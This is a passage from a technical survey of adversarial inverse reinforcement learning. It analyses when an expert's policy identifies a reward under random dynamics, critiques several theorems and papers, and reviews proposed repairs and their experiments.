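exp(return + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)).

In this model, the penalty for a lucky outcome is only the negative logarithm of its probability. For landing on the good side of the shortcut's coin flip, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69, however bad the other side is.

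If the agent receives its reward on arrival, the successful shortcut has weight ½ exp(1) ≈ 1.36, the failed shortcut has weight ½ exp(−100), which is practically zero, and the detour has weight exp(γ). The model gives the shortcut a higher probability than the detour when γ is below 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, but that probability is at most 58%.

The error grows quickly with the size of the reward. If the goal is worth 100 and γ = 0.9, the model makes the shortcut about 11,000 times as likely as the detour, even though the shortcut's expected return is 0 and the detour's is 90.

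No agent could behave as the trajectory model predicts. Gleave and Toyer point out that if a transition has probability ε, no policy can produce a trajectory containing it with probability greater than ε. The model can still assign such a trajectory a probability close to 1 if its return is high enough.

Fu and colleagues start their derivation from this model, but its error does not carry over directly to AIRL. The transition probabilities cancel when the trajectory classifier becomes a classifier of single transitions, and the policy learns from outcomes in the actual environment. A policy that took the shortcut would often end up in the bad state and receive the score for being there.

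The risk-seeking error and the realizability gap nevertheless have a common source. In the s₀ example, suppose we insert the score built from the true r and V* into the trajectory model. The weight of a move is its transition probability times exp f:

| Move from s₀ | Transition probability | exp f | Weight | Implied chance of this next state, given the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, to G | 0.9 | 0.951 | 0.856 | 98% |
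| a, to B | 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.017 | 2% |
| b, to G | 0.1 | 0.951 | 0.095 | 39% |
| b, to B | 0.9 | 0.168 | 0.151 | 61% |

The model implies that b leads to G 39% of the time, although the true probability is 10%. If f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) instead, each weight is the expert's probability of the action times the true transition probability, and the distortion disappears. The trajectory model is harmless when the score depends only on the state and action, but it becomes risk-seeking when the score is higher for luckier next states. This dependence on s' also prevents D from equalling 1/2.

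### The charge of myopia

Cao and colleagues object to trajectory models for a different reason. Under their factor-by-factor reading, described in the first section, π(a|s) is proportional to exp f(s,a). A soft-optimal agent behaves this way if its value function is constant, so they argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator.

This criticism interprets f differently from the charge of risk-seeking, which it seems to contradict because a myopic agent would not care about a distant large reward. In RiskyPath, f is the reward, and normalising over whole trajectories makes an action more likely if it can lead to large returns later. Cao and colleagues treat f as the complete score of an action, with no separate term for its later consequences. Their factor-by-factor match is exact only if Σₐ exp f(s,a) is the same in every state, which is true for f = log π_E but generally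 not for a raw reward.

Cao and colleagues' theorem allows any policy to be paired with a constant value function, so they do not claim that the myopic reading gets behaviour wrong. The reward implied by that reading equals the soft advantage up to a constant, and it has the transfer problems described earlier.

Kang applies this criticism to AIRL and reasonably concludes that the AIRL score is at first only an advantage, and that treating it as a reward requires a further argument to separate the two. Kang's closing summary also blames the myopic trajectory model for AIRL's failure to recover the advantage under random transitions. That can't be the whole explanation, because an unrestricted score f(s,a) comes from the same trajectory model and can equal log π_E under any dynamics. The failure appears only once h(s') makes the score depend on the realised next state, as Kang explains earlier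 in the same notes. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) changes the h(s') term by building the transition probabilities into the shaping.

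## When the expert's policy determines a state-only reward under random transitions (2021–2026)

If the AIRL score used the average of h(s') over an action's possible next states, instead of the one state that occurred, it could equal the soft advantage under any dynamics. The reward term could still be wrong, because several state-only rewards may explain the same policy. Kang starts from the averaged match,

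g(s) + γE[h(s')|s,a] − h(s) = r(s) + γE[V*(s')|s,a] − V*(s),

which holds for every state and action. With Δ = h − V* as before, rearranging gives

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s')|s,a] for every action a.

The left side does not depend on the action, so E[Δ(s')|s,a] must be the same for every action available in s. Conversely, any Δ with this property yields a state-only reward that produces the expert's policy. A constant Δ = c always has this property, and it only adds (1 − γ)c to the reward.

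A Δ that is not constant changes the reward by more than a constant, as Cao and colleagues prove. Where Δ is largest, its average over next states cannot exceed Δ(s), so g − r is at least (1 − γ) times the maximum of Δ. Similarly, where Δ is smallest, g − r is at most (1 − γ) times the minimum. The first bound is larger than the second, so g − r is not constant. The expert's policy therefore determines the reward up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions whose expected next value is the same for every action. Kang calls this a completeness condition on the dynamics.

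### A rank test

The condition is easy to check when the dynamics are known. Choosing a reference action b in each state s gives a matrix with one row, P(·|s,a) − P(·|s,b), for each state s and every other action a. Each row has one entry for each possible next state. A function Δ satisfies the condition above exactly when multiplying the matrix by Δ gives zero. Each row sums to zero, so constant functions always satisfy the condition, and the rank of the matrix is at most |S| − 1. The policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank equals |S| − 1.

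Cao and colleagues state the same result in terms of the matrices' kernels (the sets of vectors that each matrix maps to zero). The matrix contains only transition probabilities, so a user can run the test before collecting any demonstrations. The test gives the same result for any discount factor above zero.

The same matrix also gives a way to compute the reward. For a state-only reward, r(s) cancels when we compare two actions in the same state:

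log π*(a|s) − log π*(b|s) = γ Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b)] V*(s'), summed over s'.

These equations are linear in V*. Solving them gives r(s) = log π*(a|s) + V*(s) − γE[V*(s')|s,a] for any action a. In the previous section's example, where each of two actions had its usual result 90% of the time, the equation is log 4 = 0.9 × 0.8 × [V*(G) − V*(B)]. The difference in value is therefore 1.925, which gives the correct reward gap of 0.1925. The best-fitting AIRL score gave 0.105 from the same policy. If no state-only reward fits the policy exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest the least-squares solution, which in one sense minimizes how much the resulting reward depends on the action.

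That example fails the rank test because no action leads to the starting state, so its reward can take any value. The reward gap between G and B is still determined. Some comparisons between rewards can therefore be reliable even when the test fails, and the functions Δ that the matrix multiplies to zero show which ones are unreliable.

RiskyPath fails more seriously. It has four states but only one choice, so the matrix has a single row, with 1 for the detour and −1/2 each for the goal and the pit. Its rank is 1 instead of 3. The policy determines how much more valuable the detour is than the average of the goal and the pit, but not how the goal compares with the pit, so a reward that is the same for both could explain the expert perfectly.

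### Deterministic dynamics and simple noise

Under deterministic dynamics, each row of the matrix has a 1 for one next state x, a −1 for another next state y, and zeros elsewhere. If the two actions lead to the same state, the row is zero. Multiplying the row by Δ gives Δ(x) − Δ(y), so Δ must be equal at any two states that share a predecessor, and therefore at all states in a linked group. The rank is the number of states minus the number of linked groups. It equals |S| − 1 exactly when there is one group, which is the decomposability condition.

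Cao and colleagues extend this to environments with random transitions where every state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Weighted sums of these actions' transition probabilities (with negative weights allowed) then reproduce those of a deterministic environment, and decomposability is again necessary and sufficient.

A slippery grid shows how little randomness may matter. Suppose the agent moves to the intended cell with probability 1 − p and otherwise slips, and the distribution of slips is the same whichever direction it chose. The slips cancel when we subtract two rows:

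P(·|s,a) − P(·|s,b) = (1 − p) × (the same row on the grid without slipping).

The slippery grid has the same rank as the ordinary one for any slip probability p below 1. A grid with walls that passes the test without slipping still passes when the agent slips half the time, although the agent's preferences become weaker and harder to measure. But any slipping can rule out an exact optimum for AIRL's score. The expert's policy can therefore contain the information needed to recover the reward even when the AIRL score cannot represent it.

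### The gap in Theorem 5.1

Fu and colleagues prove their recovery theorem, C.1, only for deterministic dynamics. In the main text, they also state Theorem 5.1, which applies to any IRL method, without mentioning determinism. Under this theorem, if the dynamics are decomposable and a learned state-only reward produces the expert's policy, then that reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

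The proof correctly shows that the learned reward must be r(s) + γE[Φ(s')|s,a] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ and every action a. The next step is to conclude that all possible next states of s have the same potential. This follows if the dynamics are deterministic, because each action has one next state and the expectation is that state's potential. With random transitions, the equation only requires the expected potential to be the same for every action, which is possible even when the next states have different potentials.

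Decomposability is still necessary under random transitions. All possible next states of any given state belong to the same linked group. If there are two groups, a function equal to 1 on one group and 0 on the other has the same expected value at the next state whichever action is taken, so the reward is not determined. Decomposability is no longer sufficient, though. Cao and colleagues point to an environment with a single action that can lead from any state to any other. All its states are linked, but the agent has no choices, so watching it reveals nothing about its reward.

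The condition can also fail when the agent has real choices. On the checkerboard grid, every move leads to a cell of the other colour. If a small fraction of moves instead teleport the agent to a random cell, any two cells share a predecessor, so the environment is decomposable. But the teleporting is the same for every action and cancels in the matrix, so the rank is still |S| − 2. The policy still doesn't determine how the rewards of white cells compare with those of black cells.

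A smaller counterexample has three states. From every state, action u leads to state 2, and action w leads to state 1 or state 3 with probability 1/2 each. Every state can lead to all three, so all states are linked. Each row of the matrix is (−1/2, 1, −1/2) or its negative, so the rank is 1 when it should be 2. The function Δ = (−1, 0, +1) has an expected next value of zero under both actions. Adding Δ to the reward therefore adds Δ to V* and leaves the policy unchanged.

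Every state offers the same choice, so V* is the reward plus one constant, and the log-odds of choosing u are γ[r(2) − (r(1) + r(3))/2]. The table uses γ = 0.9 and compares three rewards, first in this environment and then in one where u leads to state 3 and w leads to state 1. In the second environment, the log-odds are γ[r(3) − r(1)].

| Reward in states 1, 2, 3 | Chooses u, original dynamics | Chooses u, new dynamics |
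|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 71% | 50% |
| −1, 1, 1 | 71% | 86% |
| 1, 1, −1 | 71% | 14% |

All three rewards are state-only and explain the expert perfectly, but they give very different policies once the dynamics change. This contradicts Theorem 5.1 as stated.

AIRL has an exact optimum in this environment because u and w never lead to the same state. As in RiskyPath, h must be equal at the two possible results of the random action at that optimum, so h(1) = h(3). The learned reward is then 0, 1, 0 plus a constant, whichever of the three rewards the expert has. If the true reward is −1, 1, 1, an agent retrained on g in the new environment chooses u 50% of the time instead of 86%. AIRL gives a unique answer here only because its score must match the advantage for every next state. The expert's behaviour provides no evidence for that answer over the other two.

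### Typical random dynamics pass

These failures depend on exact coincidences in the transition probabilities. If each action's transition probabilities are drawn independently from a continuous distribution over all the states, the only exact linear constraint on the rows is that each row's entries sum to zero. With n states and at least two actions, there are at least n rows, so the rank is n − 1 with probability 1.

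This may explain the success of the 2017 test on small random environments. With 16 states and 4 actions, the matrix has 48 rows and needs a rank of only 15. If Fu and colleagues drew their transition matrices this way, the expert's policy determined the state-only reward up to a constant, even though their recovery theorem did not apply. The reward would then be recoverable in principle, but this would not show how closely AIRL's score could approach it.

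Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the reward can be estimated from a realistic amount of data. In the three-state example, suppose that from state 2 only, action w leads to state 1 with probability 0.51 and to state 3 with probability 0.49. The rank is now 2, and the policy determines the reward up to a constant. But r(3) − r(1) can be estimated only by comparing the expert's choices in state 2 with its choices elsewhere. If the true reward is −1, 1, 1, the log-odds of u in state 2 differ from those elsewhere by 0.9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.018, so the probability of u differs by about 0.4 percentage points. An observer would need roughly 120,000 visits to each state for this difference to be twice its standard error.

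Cao and colleagues check whether the equations are well conditioned using the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. This ratio should not be too large. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The ratio uses the second smallest because the smallest is always zero here, due to the constants.

Kang concludes that all four of AIRL's restrictions are necessary, and that dropping any one brings back the shaping ambiguity: state-only functions, deterministic dynamics, a connected and fully covered state space, and an exact optimum. For determinism, this is too strong as a general claim. Kang's own derivation shows that g and h are still correct up to constants, as in the deterministic theorem, if the score matches the advantage on average and the completeness condition holds. Random transitions always put the match between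 AIRL's score and the advantage at risk, but whether they also leave the reward undetermined depends on the environment.

The verdict on state-only rewards needs no such qualification, because an action-dependent g leaves the shaping ambiguity in place in every environment.

### Several environments

Observing the expert in two environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant, even if neither environment passes the rank test. In the three-state example, observing the expert under the original dynamics gives r(2) − (r(1) + r(3))/2, and observing it under the new dynamics gives r(3) − r(1). Each matrix has rank 1, but the two comparisons together determine all three rewards up to a constant.

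Observing the expert with a different discount factor would not help here, because the expert's log-odds under the original dynamics depend on the same combination of rewards for every γ. Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors are always enough in a class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, but this result does not hold in every environment.

Their general theorem for two experts allows the reward to depend on the action. The experts share a reward but may have different dynamics, P and P̃, and different discount factors, γ and γ̃. The reward is determined up to a constant if the equations

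w(s) − γE[w(s')|s,a] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')|s,a], for all s and a,

hold only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. Here Ẽ averages over the second environment's next states. Each side is a change to the reward that leaves one expert's policy as it was, so a solution is a change that neither policy can reveal. There are nk equations for n states and k actions, and 2n unknowns.

The pair of three-state environments fails this stricter condition. It gives six equations in six unknowns, and at γ = 0.9 one solution is w = (7, 10, 9) and w̃ = (−2, 1, 0). This solution changes the reward in state 1 by −2 for action u and −0.2 for action w. Neither policy changes, but an observer who knows that the reward is state-only can rule this change out because it differs between actions. Assuming a state-only reward is therefore still useful with two environments.

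Cao and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Amin and Singh, who also observed a demonstrator in several suitably chosen environments. Because the expert's objective had no entropy term, Amin and Singh's method could determine a state-only reward only up to a positive scale factor as well as an additive constant.

### Experts with a deadline

A single environment can provide similar evidence if the expert has a deadline. At the last step, the expert considers only the next reward and any known terminal reward. With more time left, it also considers the later rewards each action can lead to. If the reward function does not change over time, comparing the expert's policies at different times helps separate immediate rewards from future ones, even when the reward depends on the action.

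Kim and colleagues analysed this case in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for deterministic dynamics and a terminal reward of zero. Cao and colleagues generalised their result to random transitions and any known terminal reward. In the deterministic version, suppose every state is at most d steps from the starting state. If the agent can stay in the starting state, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. If it cannot stay there but can return in either R or R' steps, where R and R' have no common factor, then d + RR' steps are enough.

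Their example is the earlier three-state environment, where A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. It fails the decomposability condition, but the expert can return to A in 2 or 3 steps, and B and C are each one step from A, so a horizon of 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 steps is enough. The expert's preference in A changes as the deadline approaches, and each change provides another equation.

For random transitions, Cao and colleagues replace the conditions on routes with another rank condition. For every sequence of actions from the starting state, they compute the expected discounted time spent in each state. Each sequence gives one list of times, and |S| of these lists must be linearly independent. Every state must also be reachable in the same number of steps.

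A deadline does not help on the original checkerboard grid, because the agent still cannot influence which colour comes next. Standard AIRL could not use this kind of evidence anyway, because its g and h do not depend on the time remaining.

### The random-matrix argument

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that AIRL can almost always recover a transferable reward in large environments. They use the condition rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, proposed earlier in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. P has one row per state and contains the transition probabilities averaged over the expert's choice of action.

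Zhang and colleagues model an unknown transition matrix P by drawing each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every list of probabilities summing to 1 equally likely. Using random matrix theory, they show that P − I then has one singular value equal to zero, while the others approach 1 as the number of states grows. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result. They infer that the conditions for transfer are mild and that AIRL's poor results come from the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train it.

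The result about random matrices does not support this inference, because the rank condition is the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues start with the correct equation for the error in the reward, b(s) = γE[Φ(s')|s,a] − Φ(s) for every action a. They then average over the expert's actions to get b = (γP − I)Φ. This discards the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately, which was the only restriction on Φ, so every Φ now satisfies the equation for some b.

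Next, they set b to zero, let γ approach 1 and show that Φ must be constant. But b is the error that the theorem is supposed to rule out, so setting it to zero assumes the conclusion. The theorem also assumes that the matrix γP − I has rank |S| − 1. In a discounted problem (γ < 1), its rank is always |S|, so each possible error b corresponds to exactly one potential Φ.

The rank of P − I equals the number of states minus the number of groups of states that the expert can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. Most environments have one such group, including many where behaviour reveals little about the reward. The three-state counterexample passes the rank test, with a rank of 2, and so does Cao and colleagues' environment with a single action.

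The condition can also reject an environment in which recovery is possible. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with three states. Once in state 1 or 3, the agent stays there, and from state 2 it moves to each of the three states with probability 1/3. The rank of P − I is 1, and the paper concludes that AIRL cannot recover the reward. Whether it can depends on how the probabilities arise. If state 2 has a single random action, the expert has no choice, so its behaviour is uninformative. If state 2 has three deterministic actions and the expert chooses them equally often, its indifference shows that all three states have the same value, and the reward follows up to a constant. Both environments have the same P, so no test based on P alone can distinguish them.

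Zhang and colleagues also define the optimal policy as always taking the single best action, and claim that two rewards have the same optimal policy only if their Q-functions differ by a function of the state. That claim is true for soft-optimal policies but not for policies as they define them, which show only which action is best.

A separate problem is that the flat prior implies the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, whereas in a maze it can reach only a few neighbouring cells. Zhang and colleagues extend their proof to environments with some impossible transitions, but only if these affect few rows or a slowly growing number of them. In a large maze, almost every row consists mostly of zeros. In their own maze simulation, the singular values move away from 1 as the barriers become wider.

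A larger state space makes recovery harder, even in environments that fit the prior. Suppose there are two actions, and we draw each one's transition probabilities independently from the flat distribution. The correct rank test passes with probability 1. But each action spreads the agent over all the states, so the average value of the next state is nearly the same for both. With n states, the typical difference between these averages is √(2/(n + 1)) times the standard deviation of V* across states.

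If that standard deviation is 1 and γ = 0.9, an expert in a 16-state environment typically chooses its preferred action about 58% of the time. With 2,500 states, it does so only 50.6% of the time. Distinguishing this weaker preference from indifference at two standard errors takes about 25,000 visits to each state, compared with about 170 in the smaller environment. The singular values of P − I stay close to 1 despite this loss of information, because they do not measure the differences between actions.

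## Proposed repairs and what their tests show (2020–2026)

A direct way to close the realizability gap is to replace h(s') in the AIRL score with its average over the next states an action can lead to. Zhan, Wang and colleagues do this with a learned dynamics model in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*. The average lets the score match the soft advantage when transitions are random, but it does not make the reward unique. Econometricians make it unique by fixing the reward of one action in each state. A third proposal keeps AIRL's score and changes the algorithm that trains the policy.

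### Averaging the shaping term

The new score is

f(s,a) = g(s,a) + γE[h(s')|s,a] − h(s).

The discriminator's formula stays the same, but the score no longer depends on which next state the agent happened to reach. The soft advantage doesn't depend on that either.

In the earlier example with states s₀, G and B, a state-only g with the averaged score must satisfy the same equation as in the previous section, which gave the correct value difference (1.925) and reward gap (0.1925). The discriminator then outputs 1/2 on all four moves from s₀.

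Zhan and colleagues use the Bellman argument from the first section to prove that adding γE[h(s')|s,a] − h(s) to a reward leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, provided the average is taken over the dynamics in which the agent acts. Anyone who moves the whole score to a new environment must therefore recompute that average there, or the reward will still depend on the old dynamics, as in the gambling example.

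Kang concludes that the averaged score addresses realizability, up to the error of the learned model, but not identification. Several rewards can still fit unless the dynamics satisfy the completeness condition. RiskyPath, where the expert chooses between a safe detour and a shortcut that ends in a goal or a pit, illustrates this. With the averaged score and a state-only g, every row of this table gives D = 1/2 on every transition:

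| Learned reward | Detour | Goal | Pit | Takes the shortcut, original | Takes the shortcut once it always reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 31% | 52% |
| Goal and pit equal | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| Goal and pit reversed | 1.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 31% | 15% |

With the original score, the only solution was the second row, up to a constant. With averaging, the true reward is also a solution, but so are the third row and infinitely many others.

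Zhan and colleagues' version has even more solutions, because its g depends on the action. They argue that state-only rewards are of limited use where actions matter. With an action-dependent g, however, AIRL's original score can already match the expert, as noted earlier, so the averaged term fixes a mismatch that occurs only when g is state-only. The term may still make training less noisy, since a lucky next state no longer raises the score.

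### What the error bound covers

Any learned model of the dynamics has some error. Zhan and colleagues measure it by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If this distance is at most ε and rewards have size at most R_max, they prove that for every reward R that explains the expert under the true dynamics, some reward R̂ explains the expert under the learned dynamics and satisfies

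‖R − R̂‖ ≤ γ|S|εR_max/(1 − γ).

In the proof, both rewards are written in terms of the same value function V, so they differ only in the average of V over next states, and V is at most R_max/(1 − γ).

The bound is loose. With 16 states, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, it equals 15.8, although two rewards of size at most 1 cannot differ by more than 2. In a continuous environment |S| is infinite, so the bound rules nothing out. The factor |S| is unnecessary, because it can be replaced by 2 using the definition of total variation distance.

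More importantly, the theorem guarantees that a nearby reward exists, but not that training finds it. If the model is perfect (ε = 0), each reward that explains the expert is matched with itself, at distance zero, but all the shaped versions of the true reward still explain the expert equally well. A second theorem bounds the performance gap between the optimal policies of the true and learned problems. That bound also goes to zero with ε and has the same limitation.

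### Tests on robots and Atari games

Zhan and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 that the agent could not observe. The number of random seeds per experiment is five in the text but three in the figure captions and the table of settings. They compared the method with AIRL, GAIL, and Kostrikov and colleagues' discriminator-actor-critic (DAC).

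AIRL and GAIL trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's data and limits the size of each update. DAC and the new method used soft actor-critic, which can reuse old data. In the three larger tasks, AIRL and GAIL had 10 million environment steps, while the other two methods had 1 million. The table gives the best returns with 1,000 demonstrations and omits the single pendulum, on which every method reached the maximum.

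| Task | Noise | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | DAC | Averaged shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | None | 9,357 | 9,324 | 355 | 9,360 | 9,360 |
| Double pendulum | 0.5 | 140 | 190 | 150 | 106 | 182 |
| Hopper | None | 3,263 | 3,421 | 3,386 | 3,482 | 3,507 |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 1,516 | 2,747 | 2,744 | 2,007 | 2,859 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 13,499 | 3,503 | 3,238 | 10,102 | 6,510 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 1,114 | 736 | 709 | 1,046 | 1,163 |
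| Walker2d | None | 4,521 | 3,387 | 3,624 | 4,655 | 4,397 |
| Walker2d | 0.5 | 3,269 | 1,431 | 3,051 | 3,531 | 3,498 |

These are the returns of the policies that each method trained alongside its reward. Zhan and colleagues take them as a sign that their method recovers the reward more closely, but the experiments don't compare the learned reward with the true one or train a new policy on it. In maze tests by Gleave and colleagues, AIRL's policies performed well even though the rewards it learned alongside them were far from correct.

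Even as tests of imitation, the results do not isolate random transitions as the cause of AIRL's poor performance. AIRL's worst failure came on the double pendulum without noise. GAIL almost matched the expert on that task with the same policy optimiser, so the optimiser alone cannot explain AIRL's failure. On HalfCheetah, AIRL did better with noise, earning 64% of the expert's return compared with 24% without it.

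On noisy Hopper with 100 demonstrations, AIRL earned a return of 2,790, compared with 1,490 for the expert. Part of this gap may come from reporting each method's best performance, since the expert's returns had a standard deviation of 660. If the gap is real, the policy did not match the expert, so training had not reached the exact optimum that the recovery theorem assumes.

The new method's advantage over AIRL was clearest with few demonstrations. With ten demonstrations, it scored 2,509 on noisy Walker2d against AIRL's 1,171, and 889 on noisy HalfCheetah against 464. It also needed far fewer environment steps. But besides adding the averaged term, it uses a different policy optimiser, trains the policy partly on transitions generated by its model, and sometimes picks actions based on a predicted state instead of the real one.

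One ablation removes the generated transitions. On noisy Hopper with 1,000 demonstrations, the full method reached a final return of 2,799, compared with 2,695 without generated transitions and 2,007 for DAC. The generated transitions therefore mainly made learning faster and had little effect on the final return. Standard AIRL reached 2,744 with ten times as many environment steps.

The comparison with DAC doesn't isolate the averaged term either, because DAC's discriminator has no separate reward and shaping terms. A direct test would be to train two versions with soft actor-critic, one using h(s') and the other using its average. The ablations don't include this comparison.

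Another ablation varied the size of the transition model on noisy HalfCheetah, with ten demonstrations and no generated data for the policy. Larger models predicted transitions better and led to higher returns, with diminishing gains. A poor model therefore hurts the method, but this ablation does not show how the method compares with methods that need no model.

When Zhan and colleagues raised the noise on the single pendulum from 0.5 to 0.7, the new method's return fell from 1,000 to 473 and the expert's fell from 1,000 to 271. They did not run AIRL at the higher noise levels.

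The two Atari games have random transitions because the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action. Each method received ten demonstrations and 100,000 interactions. On Space Invaders, the averaged method scored 323, an AIRL variant for images scored 148, and the expert scored 446. On BattleZone, they scored 14,400, 1,200 and 22,300 respectively. The averaged method also had a recurrent model of the game that the AIRL variant lacked, which may explain part of the large difference between them.

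### Fixing the reward of one action

Magnac and Thesmar's anchor assumption, from the first section, addresses identification instead. Write a_s for the anchor action in state s and r_A(s) for its known reward. Kang's derivation starts from the soft Bellman equation for the anchor:

log π*(a_s|s) = r_A(s) + γE[V*(s')|s,a_s] − V*(s).

The only unknown is V*, so rearranging gives

V*(s) = r_A(s) − log π*(a_s|s) + γE[V*(s')|s,a_s].

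This has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives an extra −log π*(a_s|s) at each step. For γ below 1 it has exactly one bounded solution. The other rewards follow from

r(s,a) = log π*(a|s) + V*(s) − γE[V*(s')|s,a].

Nothing in this derivation requires deterministic dynamics, a state-only reward or linked states.

Suppose a machine is either fresh or worn, and its operator can work or rest. Resting gives zero reward and always leaves the machine fresh. Working on a fresh machine wears it out half the time, and working on a worn machine leaves it worn. With γ = 0.9, suppose the operator rests 25% of the time when the machine is fresh and 50% of the time when it is worn. The anchor equations are

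V*(fresh) = −log 0.25 + 0.9V*(fresh), so V*(fresh) = 13.86

V*(worn) = −log 0.5 + 0.9V*(fresh) = 13.17.

The reward for working is then log 0.75 + 13.86 − 0.9 × (13.86 + 13.17)/2 = 1.41 when the machine is fresh and log 0.5 + 13.17 − 0.9 × 13.17 = 0.62 when it is worn. The transitions are random and the reward depends on the action, so neither AIRL's recovery theorem nor its state-only reward term would apply.

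The method depends on the assumed anchor rewards. If they are all wrong by the same amount, every recovered reward is wrong by that amount, which changes no choices in an environment that never ends. Errors that differ between states are more harmful. Suppose resting a worn machine actually has a reward of −0.5. The true rewards for working would then be 1.64 and 0.57 instead of 1.41 and 0.62. Both sets produce the observed behaviour. But if an improved machine never wears out when fresh, the operator works on it 84% of the time under the true rewards, while the recovered rewards predict 80%.

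An observer therefore needs an action whose reward is known from outside the data. For example, a firm may know the price of a new engine, or leaving a market may give a payoff of zero by definition. A robot task may have no such action.

The observer also needs to see the anchor action often enough. If the expert takes it on 10 of 1,000 visits to a state s, the estimate of log π*(a_s|s) has a standard error of about 0.3. That error carries over directly into the estimate of V*(s), and then into the estimates for states where the anchor action leads to s.

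### Estimating an anchored reward

The formulas above also require averages over next states. Hotz and Miller's classical method estimates the transition probabilities and simulates long runs in which the agent always takes the anchor action. As Kang explains, errors in the estimated transitions build up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the estimates become poor when states have many dimensions. Rust's older method solves the full soft Bellman equation again for every candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation in large state spaces.

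Neural networks can replace the tables in these methods. *Deep PQR* (Geng et al., 2020) uses an anchor action and estimates the policy (P), Q-function (Q) and reward (R) in turn.

Adding an anchor could also complete the averaging repair. Kang notes that under deterministic dynamics, AIRL's exact optimum supplies log π*, and an anchor then yields the reward. The averaged score extends this to random transitions because it can still equal log π* there. Suppose training holds g(s,a_s) at the known reward r_A(s). At the exact optimum, the averaged score for the anchor action must equal log π*(a_s|s), which is the anchor equation with h in place of V*. The only solution is h = V*, so the split between g and h is unique and g is the true reward for every action.

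Kang prefers to avoid adversarial training, because AIRL has to collect new data from its current policy and the game between policy and discriminator can be unstable. The alternative is an estimator that Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues introduced in 2025. It learns one function Q(s,a) from recorded data by minimising the sum of two losses:

- the negative log-probability of the expert's actions under the soft-optimal policy for Q
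- the squared error in the soft Bellman equation, measured only when the expert took the anchor action

The first loss determines the differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state. The second determines their level using only the anchor's reward, which is known. With unlimited data and a flexible enough Q, the minimizer equals Q* in every state the expert visits, and the soft Bellman equation then gives the reward.

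Using a single observed next state biases the second loss, as described in the section on random transitions. If action a in s₀ were the anchor, the loss at the correct Q would be 0.81 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.925² ≈ 0.27 instead of zero, and fitting would again shrink the difference between G and B. The corrected estimator removes this variance term without a full transition model, because the variance equals the smallest squared error that any function of s and a can achieve in predicting the next state's value. Kang's convergence guarantee requires further conditions, including that the function class can represent Q*.

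Penalizing the size of the reward is an easier way to get a unique answer. IQ-Learn, another method that learns Q directly, uses such a penalty. Kang shows that shaping doesn't change the rest of its objective, so the penalty alone selects the reward, and there is no reason to expect that reward to be the expert's.

### PPO or soft actor-critic

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute AIRL's mixed results to the policy optimiser. They first compared PPO with soft actor-critic on four simulated robots, using five seeds and a million recorded expert steps. Soft actor-critic, with several policy updates for each discriminator update, learned faster than PPO and came close to the expert's performance. Ni and colleagues had found that AIRL with soft actor-critic failed on similar tasks, but they used at most 16 demonstrations.

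They then tested transfer in five pairs of environments. Three pairs were point-mass mazes. One moved the wall from the right to the left, and the other two went from different training mazes to one with several walls. The remaining two pairs transferred a reward learned from the standard ant to the ant with disabled legs and to an ant with legs twice as long. They tried every combination of the two optimisers for learning the reward and training the new policy.

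| Reward learned with | New policy trained with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Soft actor-critic | Close to training on the true reward in all five pairs |
| PPO | PPO | Beat the other methods on the first maze pair, but fell well short of the row above overall |
| Soft actor-critic | Soft actor-critic | Poor |
| Soft actor-critic | PPO | Poor |

This crossed design helps separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimiser. The first and third rows use the same optimiser in the new environment, so the difference between them must come from the learned reward. The first and second rows use the same kind of reward, so the difference between them shows how much a weak optimiser can obscure a reward's quality. Rewards saved at six different points late in training also transferred well, so the result is unlikely to depend on a lucky stopping point. However, the experiment again measures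 returns, not how far g is from the true reward.

With soft actor-critic, Zhang, Liu and colleagues got the better imitator but the worse reward. This also conflicts with the argument in their paper's imitation section that a good policy cannot come from a bad reward, so it is enough to train the policy well.

Their theoretical explanation is that soft actor-critic adds an entropy bonus with weight α. They derive that the learned reward is then

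r(s) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γαE[log π*(a'|s')],

where the last term depends on the old dynamics. This derivation assumes an expert who maximises reward without any entropy bonus. With a finite set of actions, such an expert normally takes the best action every time, so log π*(a'|s') = log 1 = 0 and the extra term vanishes. If instead the expert is soft-optimal with the same entropy weight as the learner, the entropy appears in both Bellman equations and cancels. The extra term remains only when the two weights differ.

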